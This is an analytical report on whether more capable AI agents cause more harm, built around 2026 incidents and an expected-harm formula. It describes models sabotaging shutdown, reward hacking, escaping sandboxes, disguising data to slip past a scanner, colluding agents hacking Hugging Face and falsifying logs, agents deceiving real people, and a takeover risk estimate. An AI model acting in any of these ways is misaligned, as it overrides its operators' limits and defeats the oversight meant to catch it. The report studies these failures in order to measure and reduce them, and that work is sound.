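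Some apparent disobedience comes from unclear instructions. In one experiment, researchers told reasoning models to solve a series of problems and to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown program and kept working. When other researchers specified that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the resistance largely disappeared. Even a more capable model can't reliably follow conflicting instructions unless someone says which comes first, although it could stop and ask.

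### Cheating for a higher score

Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the work the score is supposed to measure, may follow a different trend from confusion or inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues allow for this by dividing bias into the gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted. Greater capability should shrink the first gap but not the second, because a model that becomes very good at a badly chosen objective will reliably do the wrong thing. They believe their own tasks had no serious gap of the second kind, so their forecast of scattered accidents doesn't extend to training that rewards cheating.

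The earlier example of a coding agent that can edit its tests suggests why the trend could go either way. On the same task, greater skill makes cheating less worthwhile. If a more capable agent's honest repairs succeed 90% of the time instead of 60%, the company has to detect just over 5% of the test edits, instead of 37%, to make honest work the better option for the agent.

But when training tasks become easy for their best models, companies move on to harder ones, where honest work rarely succeeds and they again have to catch nearly all the cheating. A more capable agent may also hide its edits better. Whether reward hacking becomes rarer therefore depends on whether companies' checks improve as fast as their tasks get harder.

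To measure the trend, researchers would have to give successive models the same opportunities to cheat and judge them all by the same rule. The cheating rate of Chen's agents, for example, doesn't show whether cheating is becoming more or less common, because they all ran on one model. Even a falling rate would be ambiguous if newer models were better at recognising tests.

### A different answer for each measure

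Larger models usually make fewer errors on a fixed set of tasks, can be steered to a wider range of outputs, and by simple measures contradict themselves less. But in the formality test, control accuracy stopped improving well before the largest model, and the early examples of inverse scaling, where larger models did worse, are a reason to check each new kind of task.

Letting a model reason for longer helps when the operator chooses to do so, but attempts that run unusually long are less predictable. An operator who knows how long a task normally takes could therefore have an agent pause for a human check when it goes far beyond that, before it does anything irreversible.

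Benchmark scores are weaker evidence that steering failures are becoming rarer, because a model can score higher by getting better at the task or by getting better at satisfying the scorer. Only the first makes steering failures rarer. The low rate of contradictions in current models is evidence of consistency, but it doesn't show whether they cheat less than earlier models.

A falling failure rate also does not necessarily mean fewer failures. If a new model fails one tenth as often but people give it 30 times as many tasks, they will see three times as many failures.

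## Whether the failures that remain become more dangerous

A failure that seldom happens can still be costly. The cost depends on how much work people give the model, how much damage a typical failure does, and how often somebody stops it in time. A rough estimate multiplies four quantities:

expected harm = tasks × failure rate × harm per failure × share not caught

Suppose a company gives a model 1,000 tasks a month. The model fails on 1% of them, each failure does 1 unit of harm if staff miss it, and staff miss 10% of the failures. The expected harm is 1,000 × 0.01 × 1 × 0.1, or 1 unit a month. The company then buys a model that fails on 0.1% of tasks. Because the new model is so reliable, the company gives it 100,000 tasks a month and lets it work on the customer database, where a missed failure does 50 units of harm. Staff no longer check closely and miss 20% of the failures. The expected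 harm is now 100,000 × 0.001 × 50 × 0.2, or 1,000 units a month.

Suppose a company replaces a model that fails once in 1,000 tasks with one that fails once in 10,000. The old model handled 1,000 tasks, and its one failure did 1 unit of harm. The new model handles 100,000 tasks and has access to the customer database, and each of its 10 failures does 100 units of harm. Total harm rises from 1 unit to 1,000, even though the new model is ten times as reliable. Heavier use explains only part of the increase, since the harm per task has also risen tenfold. To get back to 1 unit through reliability alone, the company would need a model that fails once in 10 million tasks. Keeping the model away from the customer database would be easier. If each failure then did 1 unit of harm again, the total would fall to 10. The figures are invented, and they leave out whatever the company gains from the 99,000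 extra tasks.

Multiplying averages can also understate the harm. Suppose that 90 of the new model's 100 monthly failures do 1 unit of harm each and the other ten do 491 each, so the average is still 50. If the staff miss 20 failures at random, the expected harm is 1,000, as before. If those 20 include all ten large failures, the harm is 4,920. This could happen if the same skill in the model that makes a failure serious also makes it hard to notice.

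### The best-aligned model and the greatest risk

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of customers access to Claude Mythos Preview. In the system card, the testing report published with a new model, Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, by a significant margin. It also wrote that the model "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released.

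Anthropic explained this by comparing two mountain guides. An experienced guide is more careful than a novice but may put clients in greater danger, because they hire her for harder climbs and she can take them to more remote places. Similarly, a more capable model does more damage when it goes wrong, especially if it is very good at finding security weaknesses. It often works in ways an ordinary user wouldn't expect, so casual checks miss more. Because it is useful when left alone, people give it more access and watch it less. In the formula, the failure rate falls while the other three quantities rise.

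The system card gives examples from earlier versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user asked it to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its escape on several public websites without being asked. When another researcher wanted to stop one evaluation that was no longer useful, the model stopped every similar evaluation that anyone at the company was running, despite specific warnings to be careful.

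A few times, the model hid what it had done. It once used a prohibited method to get the exact answer to an estimation question, and wrote in its reasoning that the answer it submitted should not be too accurate. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million sessions with its coding tool. At a rate just below that, 10 million sessions could still include nearly ten cover-ups.

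Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in its own use of the model, nearly all with earlier versions. After changing the training, it found no clear cover-ups or comparably severe misbehaviour in the final version, though that version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake. Anthropic is fairly confident that in these incidents the model was trying to finish a task by unwanted means, not pursuing a hidden goal.

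"Greatest" is a comparison with Anthropic's other models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". This judgement was based on separate estimates of how likely the model was to attempt a seriously harmful action and how likely the attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. Greater skill can make success more likely even when the model is less inclined to attempt harm.

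The most worrying part of the account is that Anthropic did not know how risky the early versions of the model were when it first put them to work. Its automated tests couldn't properly imitate long sessions on networked computers, where the serious incidents occurred. When Anthropic tested only the model's choices, every version looked safer than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, so a developer who looked only at the failure rate would have concluded that the danger was falling. In about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Anthropic also found signs that the model privately considered whether it was in a test, so Carlsmith's worry about models that recognise tests may also apply. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, has questioned how reliable Anthropic's assessment was.

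### Models that no longer stop at obstacles

Until recently, agents often stopped when they met an obstacle, as conventional programs do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work alone for very long periods, and that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment in which they worked. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

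In one evaluation, OpenAI asked a model to speed up the training of a small language model and to post the results only on the company's internal messaging service. The public instructions for the exercise were to post results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

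The set-up was plainly at fault, since the model had two conflicting instructions and its sandbox had a hole. But earlier models faced the same conflict in the same sandbox and gave up on posting to GitHub. The failure therefore depended on the new model's persistence as well as on the hole. The comparison with earlier models separates the effects of the set-up and the model's persistence better than most of the evidence from 2026 does.

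In another case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to recover other systems' private solutions. The model disguised what it was sending so that the scanner would not recognise it, and told the user why. A misunderstanding of the rules is unlikely to explain this. OpenAI noted that each step could look acceptable by itself, so a monitor that judges one action at a time may approve them all.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember better kept them within bounds for longer. Some of the failures may therefore have come from too little capability. OpenAI added a monitor that reviewed the whole sequence of actions and could pause the work. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught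 considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged those they missed to be of low severity. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring access.

This is good evidence that developers can reduce the share of failures that nobody catches. But it comes from the company itself and covers limited use over a short time. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened. Nobody outside the company could use the model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such incidents to a new aeroplane falling on bystanders during a test flight.

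### What the Hugging Face agents did

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had to overcome more obstacles, and they worked together to do so. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research examine the agents' records at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 took part in the attack.

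The agents that began looking for a way to cheat usually had exercises that nobody could complete as intended, and they tried to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the code that proved success in any exercise. But they had read the published paper about the exercises, and they expected the scorer to check their records and reject a code obtained by cheating. They spent days on ways to deceive it, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have got full marks just by handing in the codes.

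OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, and their instructions limited them to one assigned target. The agents crossed all three limits. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. In about 7% of the transcripts it examined, METR found false entries, where the record of an action did not match what the agent had done. All the false entries it found were small trials.

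There is plenty of evidence that the set-up was faulty. The people who wrote the exercises estimate that 30% to 40% of them are impossible. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that block hacking to measure the models' full ability, and METR thinks those classifiers would probably have stopped many of the actions. The agents all shared one internal store of software packages that did not keep its users apart, and they used it as a message board. The model behind most of the attack had also gone through training while agents were already using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet, and it may have learned then that this worked.

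The set-up can explain why the agents had the opportunity and a motive to attack, but not why they did so against their instructions. METR's findings contradict Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the models may not have regarded their work as cheating. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the exercise. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Of the 533 agents already active on the message board before the attack, over 90% joined in.

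The evidence therefore rules out a simple misunderstanding of the limits, but it can't show what the same agents would have done with exercises they could solve. To find out, researchers would have to run the same model with the same access on solvable exercises, and other models on the impossible ones. METR could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model the public can use. That figure doesn't show which model was more likely to take part, because METR does not say how many agents OpenAI started with each. Size probably doesn't explain any difference, since OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the main model as comparable in scale to Sol.

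METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address its causes, work that could take weeks or months. METR also had to use agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, for much of the reading. It caught the agents making mistakes and could not rule out that they had misled it. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop.

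The incident also exposes a weakness in the expected-harm formula, which treats failures as separate events. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a working password. There is a 70% chance that at least one agent finds a password, and if it shares the password, they all have it. At Hugging Face, one agent found working credentials on 10 July and immediately posted them for the others. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in a post on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot.

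### When the limit was never stated

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident that month. On 28 July it noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the institute had given agents a difficult security exercise and found that in 10 of 122 runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations on the live internet.

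One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, using invented identities to persuade the project's real maintainer to accept it. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them to run malicious code. Another agent posted public offers to work with other agents on the same exercise, and some of those agents used the accounts and materials it had left behind. The institute does not think anyone was harmed.

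The set-up explains more here than it does in the Hugging Face case. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the classifiers. It had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving access. The exercise was nearly impossible, and nobody monitored the runs as they happened. The agents crossed a limit that no one had written down, though any human tester would have taken it for granted.

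The institute also could not say when the agents had understood that they were dealing with the real world, and it described the evidence as mixed. The effect on the victim is the same either way, but an agent that takes everything for a fictional test needs a better way to tell tests from reality, while one that knows it is deceiving a real person needs a different correction.

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%. If the runs were a fair sample, the true rate under those conditions could be from roughly 4% to 15%. The institute traced 17 of the 19 harmful actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts are a poor basis for comparing the models, because one agent could have taken several of the actions, and the comparison also depends on how many runs each model had.

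Two days after the institute noticed the transfers, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests with faulty configurations, according to Anadolu Agency. If a test environment has an opening that its designers don't know about, an agent may mistake whatever lies beyond it for part of the test. That supports the explanation that the set-up was at fault, although a careful human tester would probably stop and ask after reaching what looked like a real company.

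The institute later ran a more informative comparison. The Next Web reported in late September that the institute had tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a complete simulation, again with the classifiers off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack on software that other systems depended on, although nobody had asked it to and the targets were out of scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. A faulty set-up can make such attacks possible for both models, but it probably doesn't explain by itself why the newer model's rate was more than four times as high.

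Still, the two percentages measure completed attacks, so they combine willingness with skill. Suppose both models attempted the attack in 30% of runs, and Sol succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in about 97%. They would then complete the attack in roughly 6.3% and 29.2% of runs, even though Astra would be no more inclined to break the rules than Sol. The expected harm would be the same whether the gap came from willingness or skill, but developers need to know which, because further training might make a model less willing but wouldn't make it less skilled. Since no real system was at risk, the results also don't show whether the models would have acted the same way outside a simulation.

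### Why training for high scores might cause this

Capability made the failures in these incidents more harmful. It may also cause some failures, as Paul Christiano argued in the Hinton Lectures of November 2026. Christiano helped invent the method of training models on human preferences that made ChatGPT possible. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking only for himself. According to the host's summary, current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Christiano says that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

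Training can make an agent more likely to break out of a sandbox even if no one rewards break-ins. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of solving a hard problem each time it tries a new approach. It succeeds 5% of the time if it stops after one attempt, 64% if it makes up to 20, and 92% if it makes up to 50. Training for high scores on legitimate tasks therefore favours agents that don't give up. Suppose such an agent is then placed in a sandbox that each attempt has a 1% chance of breaching. If it treats the sandbox as one more problem and keeps trying, as it learned to do in training, it has a 63% chance of getting out within 100 attempts.

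Penalties can make matters worse in a similar way. Suppose a model cheats crudely on 10 of every 1,000 tasks and its developers miss 10% of the cases, so one goes undetected. After they penalise the cheating they find, the model cheats on only two of every 1,000 tasks, but so subtly that they miss 80% of the cases. Total cheating has fallen by four fifths, but undetected cheating has risen from 1 case to 1.6 per 1,000 tasks. Developers who measured only the cheating they caught would see it fall from 9 cases to 0.4 and think the problem was nearly solved.

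Christiano thinks there is a high risk that AI systems will take control from people within three years. He puts the chance at roughly even if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can. In his view, the Hugging Face attack unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would. According to the host's summary, however, it did not involve treating humans as obstacles or aiming for complete control. Christiano concedes that he has no quantitative model or comparable past cases, so the figure is a subjective opinion.

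The argument depends heavily on the two missing elements. A model trained on tasks that last for hours or days may well learn to seek a high score on the current task without acquiring any ambition that outlasts it. Two findings fit this view. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview took reckless shortcuts but pursued no hidden goal, and whenever the Hugging Face agents reasoned about altering their records, METR saw them trying to fool the automatic scorer, never people. The agents also passed up some opportunities on ethical grounds. One agent that could have emailed the owner of a private dataset worried that this might be social engineering and asked the others for permission first.

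In the same records, several agents ended their own runs to help other agents, which is harder to fit to either side. An agent that cared only about its own score would not have done this. The behavior weakens the claim that training for high scores simply produces score-seekers, but it isn't reassuring, because it allowed hundreds of agents to pool their work. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. If so, they carried a useful habit into a setting where nobody wanted it, as they may also have done with persistence.

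A short horizon also offers only partial protection. The agents at Hugging Face broke into a company only to pass an exercise. An agent without long-term goals can still do serious damage if a short task gives it enough reason to get past obstacles. Christiano's argument therefore explains incidents like those of 2026 better than it predicts a takeover, which would require further steps that no model has yet been seen to take.

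### Measuring how far an agent strays

Most benchmarks would miss these failures because they record whether an agent completed its task and ignore how. Schneier and Raghavan want to measure how far an agent's actions differ from what a person meant, which they call the genie coefficient. In one of their examples, a user wanted a place in a full gym class, and his agent worked out how to cancel other people's reservations and booked him in. The agent would get a higher genie coefficient for this, even though a benchmark would count it as a success.

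The gym booking is also useful evidence because it happened to an ordinary customer, not in a test where researchers had set an impossible exercise or removed the safeguards. Test conditions therefore can't explain every failure of this kind, although the harm here was a few lost places in a class.

Measuring this requires someone to judge what the user meant. Suppose two agents each complete 90 of 100 errands, but reviewers who examine their methods find that one did something its user would have objected to on 2 errands and the other on 15. Completion rates alone would not show this difference. Reviewers would disagree about some cases, and a user who says "whatever it takes" may or may not mean it.

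Such a count would improve the estimate of the failure rate but would not measure the failures' severity. Stealing a gym place and breaking into a company would each add one to the total unless reviewers also weighed the harm. The name is also slightly misleading, because a genie does exactly what its master's words require, whereas the Hugging Face agents broke a restriction that their instructions had stated clearly. Better wording might have prevented some of the British incidents but would have done little in the Hugging Face case. A good measure would count the two kinds of failure separately, because adding more explicit limits can't make an agent safe if it ignores them.

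### Evidence that the danger can fall

Harm does not necessarily grow with each new model. Anthropic rated the later and more capable Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview on alignment but ahead of nearly all its earlier models. Mythos 5 also had the best result yet on one outside benchmark for prompt injection, and an agent that is harder for strangers to hijack is safer in one important respect. Yet Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions, and it took most of the harmful actions in the British tests. A good average on a company's own tests is evidently not enough to predict how a model will behave when it has open internet access, no classifiers and a nearly impossible task.

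Those conditions matter when extrapolating from the tests to everyday use. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. If so, a far smaller share of such failures would get through to customers than got through in the laboratory. But developers need to run some tests without the safeguards to learn what a model can do without them. As models become more skilled, these tests therefore need stronger isolation than ordinary use does. In the summer of 2026, the tests were less isolated than their designers believed.

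Developers can also decline to release a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. The company was concerned about whether the model stayed within its scope and whether it accurately reported what it had done. Both affect expected harm, because an agent that exceeds its scope fails more often, and one that misreports its actions makes failures more likely to go unnoticed.

The decision fits either reading of the other incidents. The model may have been unusually prone to exceeding limits, or OpenAI may have become less tolerant, after the summer, of behaviour it would once have accepted. In the Science Media Centre's roundup, Barez pointed out that the company had not publicly defined scope and authorisation. Baronchelli, who compared the model to a car with unreliable brakes, also said the information released so far did not show how likely it was to cause harm. To estimate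 that, outsiders would need to know how often the model had exceeded its scope, on what kinds of task, with what access, and how many of those cases OpenAI's monitors had caught. Barez welcomed the decision but did not think such choices should depend only on a company's voluntary process.
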